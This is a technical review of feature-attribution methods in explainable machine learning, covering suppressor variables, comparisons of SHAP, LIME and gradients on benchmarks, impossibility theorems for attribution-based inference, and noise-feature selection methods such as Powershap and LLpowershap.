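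An example shows how x₂ improves the prediction. If x₁ = 0 and nothing else is known, the two classes are equally likely. If x₂ is also known to be −1, h₁ was probably close to −1, so x₁ was probably 1 before h₁ was added. The probability of class 1 is then 99.9%.

In causal terms, x₁ is a collider, meaning that two other variables, the class and the noise, both influence it. The class and the noise are independent, but they become dependent once x₁ is known. The spurious association created by conditioning on a collider is called collider bias, and *cc-Shapley* (2026) therefore treats it and suppression as two aspects of the same phenomenon.

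### What the methods return

For the case x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −1, the classifier's output is 1.01. The main methods score the two features as follows:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (absolute value) | 1 | 1.01 |
| LIME | 1 | −1.01 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 0 | 1.01 |
| Marginal SHAP | 0 | 1.01 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Because the model is linear, its gradients equal its weights for every input. LIME fits another linear model to it, so LIME's coefficients are proportional to those weights. Integrated gradients and marginal SHAP multiply each weight by the feature's distance from zero, which in this example attributes the whole prediction to the feature that is pure noise.

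Conditional SHAP divides the output of 1.01 equally between x₁ and x₂, because the expected output stays at 0 until both values are known. Knowing only x₁ = 0 leaves it at 0. So does knowing only x₂ = −1, because the expected value of x₁ is then −1.01, which cancels the contribution of x₂.

Over the whole dataset, the mean absolute marginal SHAP value is about 1.12 for x₁ and 0.57 for x₂, so the suppressor gets about a third of the total. Wilming and colleagues warn that ranking the features does not solve the problem, citing the setting in which x₂ has twice the weight of x₁. Ranking by gradient does fail there, but the mean absolute marginal SHAP value of x₂ can never exceed that of x₁ in this example. The value for x₂ equals |c| times the average size of h₁, and adding the class signal to h₁ can only increase its average size. In a larger dataset, however, a suppressor can easily outrank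 other features that have a weak but real relation to the outcome.

Some methods give x₂ a score of zero. The simplest, Pattern, replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. For x₂ this covariance is cs₁s₂ + ks₂², which is zero at the best k because the best classifier removes everything related to x₂ from its output. The score for x₁ is 1.29. Wilming and colleagues found that the methods that give x₂ a zero score all use the correlations in the training data, whereas the gradient and LIME use only the model.

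A common way to check an explanation is to remove or shuffle the high-scoring features and see whether the model gets worse. This check cannot detect a suppressor. Shuffling x₂ lowers the classifier's accuracy from 97% to about 81%, which is below the accuracy with x₁ alone, so a method that gives x₂ a high score passes the check.

### Which association should an explanation respect?

The second feature, x₂, satisfies the marginal null because it is independent of the class. It violates the conditional null, as the case with x₁ = 0 shows. It also violates the model null if its value is redrawn independently of x₁, because the variance of the noise in the output then rises from 0.29 to 1.31. Selecting x₂ is therefore a Type-I error only if the goal is to find features associated with the outcome.

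Haufe and colleagues argue that most users want to know whether a feature is statistically associated with the outcome. They propose that a non-zero score should imply such an association, and call this the statistical association property. Their argument is based on how people use explanations. A doctor who checks a model against medical knowledge may reject a good model because it highlights age. A researcher may report a suppressor as a discovery, and someone looking for a treatment may try to change a variable that has no effect on the disease. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a clinician who sees that a patient's sex influenced a diagnosis and wrongly concludes that the disease is related to sex.

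A high score for x₂ can be defended on the grounds that the model uses it. If x₁ stays at 0 and x₂ changes from −1 to 1, the prediction flips from one class to the other, and an explanation of the model that left out x₂ would miss this. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum defend marginal SHAP on similar grounds. Haufe and colleagues accept that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses.

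But they question what "using" a feature means. In a second example, x₁ = Y − x₂ and the best model is x₁ + x₂, which equals Y exactly. Editing x₂ in the model's input changes the output, but if x₂ changed in the real world, x₁ would change with it and the output would stay the same. Similarly, a hiring model might put weight on an applicant's sex to remove differences between the sexes from some other measure. This is a good reason to find out how a model uses a feature, but a weaker reason to score it zero, because an auditor still needs to know that changing the recorded sex can change the decision.

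The association property can also exclude variables that affect the outcome only through an interaction. If two coin flips determine an outcome only together, each satisfies the marginal null, so the property would rule out a score for either. *cc-Shapley* notes more generally that variables can provide information together that none provides alone. One scientific use that Haufe and colleagues describe is finding unknown genes that cause a disease through a complex interaction, but some of those genes could fail their test.

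Real suppressors are also unlikely to be completely unrelated to the outcome, as Wilming and colleagues acknowledge. If x₂ contained even a little of the class signal, the marginal null would be false and a test with enough data would reject it, even though x₂ still mainly served to cancel noise.

Haufe and colleagues write that developers, regulators and doctors need different information, and that each purpose needs its own formal definition of a correct explanation. The choice of definition also matters for error control. A test of the conditional null with valid p-values should select x₂, and it will do so more reliably with more data. Bounding the error rate therefore does not protect a reader who assumes that the selected features are associated with the disease.

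### Benchmarks with known answers

In real data nobody knows for certain which features are relevant, so researchers test attribution methods on artificial images. The linear benchmark in *Scrutinizing XAI* uses images of 8 × 8 pixels. The class signal occupies the upper-left and lower-left corners, and strong noise unrelated to the class occupies the upper-left and upper-right corners. A classifier can use the upper-right corner to remove noise from the upper-left one. Wilming, Budding and colleagues generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths, trained linear classifiers on them, and measured how often a relevant pixel outscored an irrelevant one. LIME and permutation importance ranked the relevant pixel higher only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and barely improved when the signal became strong enough for near-perfect classification, while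 the Pattern method approached a perfect score.

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the approach to non-linear problems. Each of their datasets contained 40,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels showing T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on a noisy background. There were four tasks:

- Tell a T in one corner from an L in the opposite corner.
- Do the same when the shape multiplies the background instead of being added to it.
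- Tell the shapes apart when they appear at random positions and rotations.
- Decide whether a T and an L in the same image are both light or both dark, or whether they differ.

The backgrounds were independent noise, smoothed noise or photographs. Smoothing creates suppressors because it makes pixels outside the shape correlate with pixels inside it. The study tested 16 attribution methods on up to three kinds of model for each task, along with four baselines that do not use the model, such as edge-detection filters.

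Explanations were usually worse on smoothed noise than on independent noise. When shapes moved on a smoothed background, an edge filter outperformed nearly every attribution method. No method was best in every case, and models with similar accuracy could produce explanations of very different quality. Neural-network versions of Pattern did well on the linear task but poorly when the shapes moved.

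The comparison of backgrounds is partly confounded because signal strength was chosen separately for each background, which left the shapes fainter on smoothed noise than on independent noise in three of the four tasks. A later paper, *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025), avoids this problem by keeping signal strength fixed on the light-or-dark task while gradually replacing independent noise with smoothed noise. Every method it compared got worse except its own, PatternLocal. This result makes suppressors a more convincing explanation.

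The light-or-dark task also shows how hard it is to apply the marginal null consistently. Each shape is light in half of the images in each class, so no single pixel is associated with the class. XAI-TRIS still counts the pixels in the shapes as relevant, because its definition of relevance also includes features that are related to the class by construction.

### Salience or information?

In a well-known 2019 case, an attribution method highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, and the watermark was more common in one class than the other. Many people took this as evidence that such methods reveal what a model has learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested that interpretation in *Feature salience* (February 2026).

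They used 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and trained 25 convolutional neural networks, a standard type of image classifier, in each of three settings. In the first, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark, so the watermark was informative about the class. In the second, half of the pictures in each class had it, so it was uninformative but could act as a suppressor. In the third, no training picture had it. They then applied five attribution methods to the same test pictures with and without the watermark.

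The networks differed in how much they relied on the watermark. Those trained with the informative watermark ranked a random dog picture above a random cat picture 92% of the time on similar test data, but 79% of the time when the watermark was equally common in both classes. The attribution scores hardly reflected this difference. In all three settings, the average score inside the watermarked area was roughly twice the average for the whole picture when the watermark was present, and about equal to it when the watermark was absent.

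The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2% to 3%. A cut-off on these scores would therefore select the watermark about as often when it is independent of the outcome (the marginal null) as when it is not.

Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores mainly reflect salience, meaning how much a structure stands out in the picture. Their strongest evidence comes from reversing the colour encoding, so that dark pixels have high values and bright ones have low values. The reversed pictures contain the same information, and networks trained on them performed about equally well. But two of the five methods, including a version of SHAP, gave the watermarked area a lower score when the watermark was present. Integrated gradients did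 the same in two of the three settings. This is understandable for integrated gradients, because reversing the encoding changes a pixel's distance from a baseline of zero.

The third setting is harder to interpret. The watermark scored highest for networks trained without it, but it also lowered their accuracy, from 90% on clean pictures to 87% when half the pictures in each class had it. Because the watermark influenced the networks' output, some of its score may correctly describe the model. This makes the result less clear as evidence that the scores do not show what a model has learned.

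In a second experiment, with 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles, Clark and colleagues changed the brightness of whole images. Four of the five methods again gave brightness more importance in brighter pictures, whether or not it had been informative in training. Both experiments used one type of network and the methods' default settings, so the relative influence of salience and information may differ with other networks or settings.

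### PatternLocal

PatternLocal is an attempt to reduce high scores for suppressors in non-linear models. Gjølbye and colleagues combine LIME with Pattern:

1. Fit a linear model around the case to be explained, as LIME does.
2. Take real training cases and weight them by how close they are to that case.
3. Compute the linear model's output for each of them.
4. Score each feature by its weighted covariance with that output, divided by the output's variance plus a small constant that stabilises the result.

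Their illustration has two signals, a and b, and a noise term d. The features are x₁ = a + d, x₂ = b − d and x₃ = d, and the class depends on whether a and b have the same sign. The best model uses (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which removes the noise and leaves a × b. Its gradients always satisfy w₁ − w₂ + w₃ = 0, so x₃ usually has a non-zero gradient. However, the covariance of x₃ with the linear output is the variance of d times (w₁ − w₂ + w₃), which is zero.

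That calculation uses covariances over the whole dataset, and weighting cases by closeness changes those covariances. For example, suppose all three variables have variance 1 and a case has a = 2 and b = 1. The gradients are in the proportion 1 : 2 : 1, so the suppressor has 25% of the total. If the weight of a training case at distance D is exp(−D²/2), PatternLocal reduces this to 10% instead of zero. In a very small neighbourhood, the scores return to the original proportions. The method therefore needs a neighbourhood wide enough to capture the correlations between features, but narrow enough for a linear model to be a good approximation.

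On the XAI-TRIS images, PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other methods on the light-or-dark task and on moving shapes, except that edge filters matched or beat it for moving shapes on smoothed noise. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned PatternLocal, and the competing methods that have settings, by comparing explanations with the true locations of the shapes on separate validation images. Users can't tune the methods this way on real data because they don't have the correct answers.

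They also tested PatternLocal on brain scans with artificial lesions, dividing each scan into small regions. They measured how far the scores would have to move to match the lesions, as a fraction of the largest distance in the image. Over all regions, PatternLocal did worse than integrated gradients, at 0.166 against 0.101. When they kept only regions with a score above 0.9, PatternLocal did best, at 0.102 against 0.166 for integrated gradients and 0.196 for LIME. PatternLocal selected an average of 2.5 regions per scan, compared with 4.5 for LIME.

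The cut-off of 0.9 is not tied to an error rate. Even among the regions it kept, about 83% of PatternLocal's total score fell on pixels outside the lesions. Part of this is unavoidable because the regions do not follow the outlines of the lesions. Gjølbye and colleagues caution that the method can still give importance to the wrong features and that its maps are "suggestive rather than definitive".

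## What a high score proves about the model

A high score does not prove that the model uses a feature, because conditional SHAP can give a high score to a feature that the model ignores. A suppressor variable can also get a high score although it is unrelated to the outcome, but in that case the model does use the variable.

Take the model f(x) = x₁, which makes no use of x₂. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is ρ. The best estimate of x₁ from x₂ alone is ρx₂, so the expected outputs are:

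| Known features | Expected output |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| x₁ | x₁ |
| x₂ | ρx₂ |
| x₁ and x₂ | x₁ |

Revealing x₂ first changes the expected output by ρx₂, and revealing it after x₁ changes nothing. The score for x₂ is the average of these two changes, ρx₂/2, which leaves x₁ − ρx₂/2 for x₁. With ρ = 0.9, a patient with x₁ = x₂ = 1 gets scores of 0.55 for x₁ and 0.45 for x₂. For a patient with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1, the scores are 0.05 and 0.45, so x₂ ranks first even though the model doesn't use it. Over the whole dataset, x₂ gets about 42% of the total mean absolute SHAP value. These scores are exact, so more data or sampling would not change them.

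*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the general rule that a feature the model ignores always scores zero under marginal SHAP, but under conditional SHAP this holds only if the features are independent. The model null is true for x₂ because changing its value never changes the output. Selecting x₂ is therefore a Type-I error if the claim is about what the model uses. The score is easier to defend if the aim is to find features that are informative about the prediction, since x₂ predicts the output well when x₁ is unknown.

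Marginal SHAP gives x₂ a score of zero, but it runs the model on implausible inputs. For the patient with x₁ = 1, about 16% of the values it draws for x₂ are below −1, while only about one in 150,000 real patients with x₁ = 1 has an x₂ that low. This does no harm here because the model ignores x₂.

### Inference from a score as a hypothesis test

If an exact marginal SHAP score is not zero, the model's output must depend on the feature for at least some inputs. Users usually want to know something more specific, such as whether a particular patient's prediction would change if the feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such questions cannot in general be answered from the score. It cites a clinical-trials study that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results.

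They treat the user's inference as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that the output stays the same when feature j moves by up to δ from the patient's value, and the alternative that the output rises with the feature. The user sees only the scores and decides whether to reject the null, perhaps with the help of a coin flip. Two numbers measure the quality of the decision:

- **Specificity** is the lowest probability, over all models that satisfy the null, that the user does not reject it. One minus the specificity is the worst-case Type-I error rate.
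- **Sensitivity** is the lowest probability, over all models that satisfy the alternative, that the user rejects the null.

The theorem applies to attribution methods with two properties:

- A method is **complete** if the scores sum to f(x) − E[f(X)], the model's output minus its average output over a baseline distribution.
- A method is **linear** if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

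For any complete and linear method, and any way of drawing conclusions from its scores,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

If a user accepts a Type-I error rate of 5%, the test's sensitivity is therefore at most 5%. The user could reach that same sensitivity by ignoring the scores and rejecting the null at random 5% of the time.

The theorem has two conditions. First, the feature must be able to take values more than δ away from the patient's, and the baseline must include some of these values. If the baseline is the training data, one case with such a value is enough. Second, the class of possible models must include models that behave as either hypothesis specifies near the patient and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks meet the second condition. Linear models do not, and for them the scores do show how the model behaves.

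### Why the proof works

The score depends on the model's average output, which includes its behaviour far from the patient. Suppose a model has one input, a blood measurement spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the patient's value is 0. Completeness then fixes the score at f(0) minus the average of f. The models f = 0, f = x and f = −x all output 0 for this patient and 0 on average, so all three score zero. Now add to each of them the function

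h(x) = −3.125 × max(|x| − 0.2, 0).

This function is zero within 0.2 of the patient and averages −1 overall. Adding it raises the score from 0 to 1 without changing the model's behaviour near the patient. So whether the score is 0 or 1, the model's output near the patient could rise with the measurement, fall with it or stay the same. Replacing 3.125 with another number can produce any other score, and by linearity the same argument applies to models with many features.

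If a model satisfying the null and a model satisfying the alternative have the same scores, the user must reject the null with the same probability r for both. The specificity is then at most 1 − r, and the sensitivity is at most r.

Marginal SHAP is complete and linear, and so is integrated gradients under mild smoothness conditions. Conditional SHAP is not linear in this sense, because it can give x₂ a nonzero score in the model f(x) = x₁, where linearity would require zero. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar theorem to hold for conditional SHAP but leave the proof to future work. Their theorem also does not cover LIME, the gradient, or SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input.

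The gradient shows how the output responds to a small enough change, but how small the change must be depends on how quickly the gradient itself changes. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave. By this standard, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree. The methods become informative if the model is known to be simple, for example if its gradients and curvature are limited or it is a tree of limited depth.

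### How often the inference fails

Worst cases may be rare among the models that people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also look at averages over simple models, such as f(x) = ax² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the feature has mean 0 and a variance between ½ and 1, the score at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the slope for about 30% of these models.

They also trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and explained 20 test cases per dataset. For each feature they examined, they moved the value up and down by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. They then tested whether the scores could be used to tell if raising or lowering the feature gave a higher average output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

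SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of these experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image tests changed single pixels, so they are weak evidence about scores for larger patches. The results were similar when the changes were as large as half the range of values, which counts against the objection that SHAP compares a patient's value with the whole range and is not designed for questions about small changes.

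In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) asked a question that suits SHAP better, whether the scores fall on the part of an image that a network needs. They took photographs of two similar bird species, assigned the labels at random, and altered the images in one class, for example with a watermark, so that only the alteration could predict the label. Of 100 networks, 70 reached an accuracy above 95%, so these 70 must have relied on the alteration. SHAP did best of five methods, yet only 69% of its total score fell within the altered area, which covered 40% of the image on average. Some of the remaining 31% may be correctly placed, because the networks may have reacted slightly to other pixels.

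### Asking the model directly

A user who can state the question precisely can answer it by running the model repeatedly. Suppose the question is whether raising a feature by up to δ ever changes the output by at least ε. Bilodeau and colleagues draw n values at random from that range, run the model on each, and reject the null if the output changes at all. If the output never changes within the range, the test never rejects, so its Type-I error rate is zero.

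The test can still miss a change that occurs only in a small part of the range. To limit this risk, Bilodeau and colleagues assume that the output changes by at most L per unit of the feature. A change of ε then cannot be an isolated spike, because the output must also differ at nearby values. They give the sensitivity as

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. The formula assumes that the largest change is not too close to either end of the range. If it is exactly at one end, half of the surrounding interval falls outside the range, so the factor of 2 disappears and a sensitivity of 90% takes 11 runs.

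Changing ten features together takes far more runs, because the fraction 2ε/(Lδ) is then raised to the tenth power. Reaching a sensitivity of 90% takes about 22,000 runs, or about 22 million if the largest change is in a corner of the range. A tight value of L is also hard to obtain for a neural network. Without one, finding no change is weak evidence that the model ignores the features, but a single observed change still proves that it responds to them. Tests of the model null also rerun the model with replaced values.

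### A classifier that SHAP ranks misleadingly

SHAP rankings can mislead even when the features are independent and every input is equally plausible. In *Explainability is Not a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2024) imagine a college that predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will do. The model uses honours status, whether the student's household is urban, and field of study (humanities, arts or sciences). All twelve combinations are equally likely.

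The model predicts one activity for every honours student. For other students, it predicts seven if they study arts and come from an urban household, four if they study arts and don't come from an urban household, and zero if they don't study arts. The case to explain is an honours student from an urban household who studies sciences.

Her honours status alone guarantees the prediction of one. Marques-Silva and Huang call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee that prediction. Here the only such set contains just honours status, so household and field are irrelevant. The SHAP calculation for honours status is:

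| Coalition S | Weight | v(S) | v(S) with honours added | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 17/12 | 1 | −5/12 |
| household | 1/6 | 5/3 | 1 | −2/3 |
| field | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| household and field | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

The relevant feature's weighted average is exactly zero. Household has an effect only when it is revealed first, and scores (5/3 − 17/12)/3, or about 0.08. Field has an effect when it is revealed first or directly after household, and scores −11/36 − 7/36 = −0.5. Keeping the two features with the largest absolute scores would select both irrelevant features and leave out the relevant one. Taking the zero to mean "no effect", as in the clinical-trials study, would also be wrong.

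If the model instead predicts two and three activities for the arts students without honours, the scores become 0.28 for honours status, 0.03 for household and −0.22 for field. Honours status now ranks first, although no honours student's prediction has changed. The original score of exactly zero depends on carefully chosen numbers, but the misleading ranking does not. If the model predicted eight activities instead of seven in the original version, honours status would score −0.06 and still rank last.

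*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that functions with similar problems exist for any number of yes/no features above a very small minimum. The proof does not show how common they are, but Marques-Silva and Huang also checked every non-constant yes/no function of four such features. For more than 99% of these functions, an irrelevant feature received a non-zero score on some input, and for 1.9% an irrelevant feature ranked first. These percentages do not carry over to practice, because trained models are not a random sample of such functions. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with a continuous model, so the problem is not limited to yes/no features.

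### In defence of SHAP

In these examples, "irrelevant" means only that a feature has no influence on the individual prediction being explained. Field of study is irrelevant to this student's prediction, but the model uses it for students without honours. SHAP scores account for the difference between her prediction of 1 and the average of 1.42. Before her honours status is known, learning that she studies sciences lowers the expected number of activities from 1.42 to 0.5, so a negative score for field is reasonable. The scores are correct for that purpose, but they mislead a user who wants to know what her own prediction depends on, since the model would still predict one activity if her household and field were replaced at random.

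*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) challenges defenders of Shapley values to identify families of classifiers for which these values provably do not mislead. Limiting the depth of a tree is not enough, because the student model needs at most three levels. But in models that add up separate functions of each feature, marginal SHAP always gives irrelevant features a score of zero, although a relevant feature can also score zero if the patient's value contributes exactly the average amount.

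Part of the problem in the student example comes from averaging the predicted numbers of activities, which lets large predictions for other students dominate the scores. Applying SHAP to whether the model predicts exactly one activity fixes this. The model does so for all honours students and no one else, so honours status scores ½ and the other features score zero. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) tested this change on six small decision trees. Ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 4 to 15 inputs per tree, and the modified version never did.

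This fix cannot help if the model's output is already yes or no. In an example from Huang and Marques-Silva, the output is 1 if x₄ = 1 and exactly two of the other three features are 1. When all four are 1, the output is 0, and changing x₄ would leave it at 0. Yet x₄ has the largest absolute score, at 0.17, compared with −0.12 for each of the others.

In their fuller correction, Létoffé and colleagues redefine v(S) as 1 if the values in S guarantee the prediction, and 0 otherwise. Honours status then scores 1 and the other two features score 0. In the four-feature example, x₄ scores 0 and the others score 1/3 each. They prove that a corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant, so selecting every feature with a non-zero score cannot produce a false selection in this sense.

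The corrected scores are still Shapley values. A Shapley score requires a choice of game, and SHAP's averaging is one such choice, as *Shapley Revisited* (2025) explains. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), an earlier version of the article with the student example, called Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed". In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) argue instead for keeping Shapley values and correcting the definition of SHAP scores.

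The correction handles the examples by changing what the score measures. The score no longer shows whether a feature raised or lowered the output, or by how much. Each coalition's value is also all-or-nothing, because a single exception among the possible inputs reduces it from 1 to 0.

Computing the corrected scores is NP-hard even for some models whose ordinary SHAP scores can be computed quickly. For complex models, the tool nuSHAP therefore checks the guarantee only on a sample of inputs, which can be the training data. This check can mislead when features are continuous. If nobody else in the sample has a patient's exact blood pressure, blood pressure alone will appear to guarantee the prediction for that patient.

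Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets, using an overlap measure that is 1 for identical rankings. The average overlap ranged from 0 on handwritten digits to 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers, and was below 0.6 on nine of the datasets. They conclude that the two tools are essentially uncorrelated, which is too strong for the iris data. Since the tools define importance differently, the disagreement does not show which ranking is more useful.

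## Comparing SHAP values with those of added noise features

SHAP scores have no natural cut-off, but a user can create one by adding features that are irrelevant by construction, such as columns of random numbers, and keeping only the real features that score higher. This takes a few extra lines of code and no statistical theory, so it is the easiest remedy to apply.

The best-known version, Boruta, adds a shuffled copy of every real feature. Shuffling keeps a column's values but breaks their connection to the outcome. Over many runs, Boruta counts how often each real feature scores higher than the best shuffled copy, then tests whether that count could be due to chance. BorutaShap does the same with SHAP values. *Auditing automated research assessment* (2026) combines a variant of Boruta with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to choose features for classifying researchers.

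### Powershap

Verhaeghe, Van Der Donckt and colleagues (2022), in *Powershap*, replaced the shuffled copies with a single random column, which saves time because the number of features no longer doubles. The method works as follows:

1. Add a column of random numbers spread evenly between −1 and 1.
2. Train the model on a random 80% of the cases.
3. Compute SHAP values on the other 20%, and take each feature's mean absolute value as its score.
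4. Repeat with a new random column and a new split, for ten runs at first.
5. Average the random column's scores over all the runs.
6. For each real feature, let p be the share of runs in which that average is higher than the feature's score.

Powershap selects a feature if p is below 0.01. With 100 runs or fewer, the feature must therefore beat the average noise score in every run.

Powershap then uses a power calculation to check whether ten runs are enough. For each feature that has passed so far, it divides the difference between the feature's mean score and the noise column's mean score by their pooled standard deviation. Assuming that both sets of scores follow t-distributions, it calculates how many runs a t-test at the 0.01 level would need to detect that difference 99% of the time. A difference of one standard deviation requires about 25 runs. Powershap takes the largest number of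 runs required for any of these features, adds up to ten runs at a time, and recalculates.

Verhaeghe and colleagues acknowledge that their p-values are too small. If they added 1 to both the number of losses and the number of runs, as the conditional randomization test does, a feature that beat the noise feature in all ten runs would get a p-value of 1/11 instead of 0. They keep the simpler formula because it allows a fixed cut-off with fewer runs. They call the test heuristic and do not claim that it bounds the FWER or the FDR.

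### LLpowershap

*LLpowershap* (Madakkatel and Hyppönen, 2024) changes both the score and the comparison with noise features. Ordinary SHAP measures how far a feature moves the prediction, even in the wrong direction. Suppose a model has used an irrelevant feature to memorise a mislabelled training patient. For a new patient with identical values and the correct label, that feature gets the same high SHAP score. LLpowershap instead uses Shapley values of the prediction error, which are high only if the feature reduces the error. It computes them on a fifth of the cases, held out from training.

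The method adds five noise columns, drawn from uniform, normal, exponential, logistic and Cauchy distributions, and keeps the highest of their scores in each run. Madakkatel and Hyppönen found that a single column was too weak a benchmark for the new scores. In one example, the method selected 15 irrelevant features with one noise column and none with five.

After 20 runs, each real feature has 20 scores, as does the best noise column. A Mann–Whitney test compares the two sets by how often a score from one exceeds a score from the other, and gives a p-value. The cut-off is again 0.01 and the target power 99%. If the power calculation shows that more runs are needed, LLpowershap adds ten at a time, up to three times by default.

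Neither method corrects for the number of features. Madakkatel and Hyppönen applied LLpowershap to UK Biobank data on cancer with more than 2,800 features, and it selected 41. Even if the p-values were valid, a cut-off of 0.01 would allow up to 28 false selections on average. They note that an earlier study of theirs also reported all 41 as important, but that study used UK Biobank data too, so it does not independently confirm the result.

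### Simulation results

Madakkatel and Hyppönen also compared the methods on simulated datasets in which between 3% and 90% of the features were informative. The table gives the number of null features that each method wrongly selected, averaged over 25 datasets of 5,000 cases each.

| Method | 20 features | 100 features | 250 features | 500 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLpowershap | 0 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
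| powershap | 0.12 | 1.88 | 2.44 | 3.92 |
| BorutaShap | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| shapicant | 1.12 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.04 |
| *Null features available* | *12.6* | *62.8* | *157.2* | *314* |

Shapicant, the fourth method, shuffles the outcome instead of the features and compares SHAP scores before and after. It did much worse with more data. With 10,000 cases and 20 features, it selected 5.84 of the 12.6 null features.

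At worst, powershap selected 1.88 of 62.8 null features, an error rate of 3% per null feature, which is three times its nominal 1%. LLpowershap stayed below 0.3% throughout and lost little power. When 250 of 500 features were informative, it found 201 of them, compared with 214 for powershap and 66 for BorutaShap.

These are good results, but the simulation suits the methods because its null features, like the added noise, were random columns unrelated to anything else in the data. Madakkatel and Hyppönen claim that LLpowershap finds more informative features with less noise than its competitors. They recommend it as a screening step before further analysis, but do not claim a guaranteed error rate.

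### Repeated runs on the same data

The conditional randomization test compares a feature's real score with the scores of many redrawn copies of that feature. Powershap instead compares many scores of the real feature with the average noise score. Its p-value doesn't account for how much the noise scores vary around that average.

This matters because the noise column changes in every run and the real feature does not. A null feature that is correlated with the outcome by chance in this dataset keeps that advantage from run to run. Two random training sets of 80% share, on average, 80% of their cases, so in a linear model the weight that a null feature gets by chance has a correlation of about 0.8 between runs. If the feature's values are distributed like the noise, it scores above the average noise score in all ten runs more than 10% of the time. With ten independent datasets, this would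 happen well under 1% of the time. The tree models in the simulation made fewer errors than this calculation suggests, but the method does not ensure that other models will.

LLpowershap uses a stricter benchmark, the best of five noise columns. A null feature that behaves like those columns has a one in six chance of beating all five in each run, but this is an average over datasets, and in some datasets it will win much more often. Suppose a null feature wins 65% of all comparisons between its scores and the best noise scores. The Mann–Whitney p-value is about 0.05 after 20 runs and 0.005 after 50, so the feature fails at first and later passes on the same data. The test treats the runs as independent observations, and with enough of them it will detect any difference, however small.

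If a null feature's score hardly changes between runs, it wins more than half of the comparisons whenever it lies above the median of the best noise score. The probability of this is 1 − 0.5^(1/5), so at most about 13% of null features should pass this way. The simulation results are far below this limit, but adding runs moves the test towards it. Powershap does not have this particular weakness, because each extra run, up to 100, gives a null feature another chance to fail.

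In *When Features Beat Noise*, Sinha, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) state the assumptions explicitly. Their method draws bootstrap samples (random samples of the cases with replacement), tests whether a feature's scores tend to exceed the best noise score, and applies the Holm correction, a less strict version of Bonferroni. They prove that the test for each feature has the right Type-I error rate if the scores of null features and noise columns are interchangeable and the runs are independent. They acknowledge that bootstrap samples are not fully independent, and leave a strict guarantee for the FWER to future work.

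In their simulations with 1,000 observations and 50 features, 30 of them irrelevant, the new method wrongly selected between 12% and 29% of the irrelevant features, depending on how correlated the features were. Even 12% means an average of 3.6 false selections per dataset, when the Holm correction is supposed to make a single one unlikely. Boruta's rate reached 39%. With 500 observations, the new method's rate was close to the nominal level, so the rate at one sample size is a poor guide to the rate at another.

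### A simulated feature with a known p-value

The R package XAItest takes a different approach. Its simThresh system adds one feature that is deliberately related to the outcome, just strongly enough to have a chosen p-value in a classical test. Fievet and Hergalant (2026), in *XAItest*, describe the procedure:

1. Choose a target p-value, such as 0.01 after a Bonferroni correction.
2. Simulate a feature that has this p-value in a t-test if the outcome is a category, or in a correlation test if it is a number.
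3. Train one model on the real features and the simulated one.
4. Use the simulated feature's importance score as the cut-off for SHAP, LIME or another method.

The aim of the comparison is to find features that classical tests miss. In Fievet's tutorial for *XAItest*, a t-test detects two of the three informative features in a dataset of 100 samples. It misses the third, with a p-value of 0.21, because the feature's mean is similar in both classes, although its distribution has two peaks in one of them. The feature's SHAP score is 0.00067, above the cut-off of 0.00036, and all ten null features score below it. With LIME, one null feature is wrongly selected.

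Fievet then removes the two easy features and repeats the analysis. Of the four null features that the tutorial lists, one now exceeds the cut-off for SHAP, two exceed it for a random forest's built-in importance score, and all four exceed it for LIME. The package gives these scores an intermediate mark of 0.5, rather than the 1 that indicates significance, but in the first analysis it also gave 0.5 to the SHAP score of the third informative feature. In a regression example with four null features, one has a SHAP score three times that of the simulated feature.

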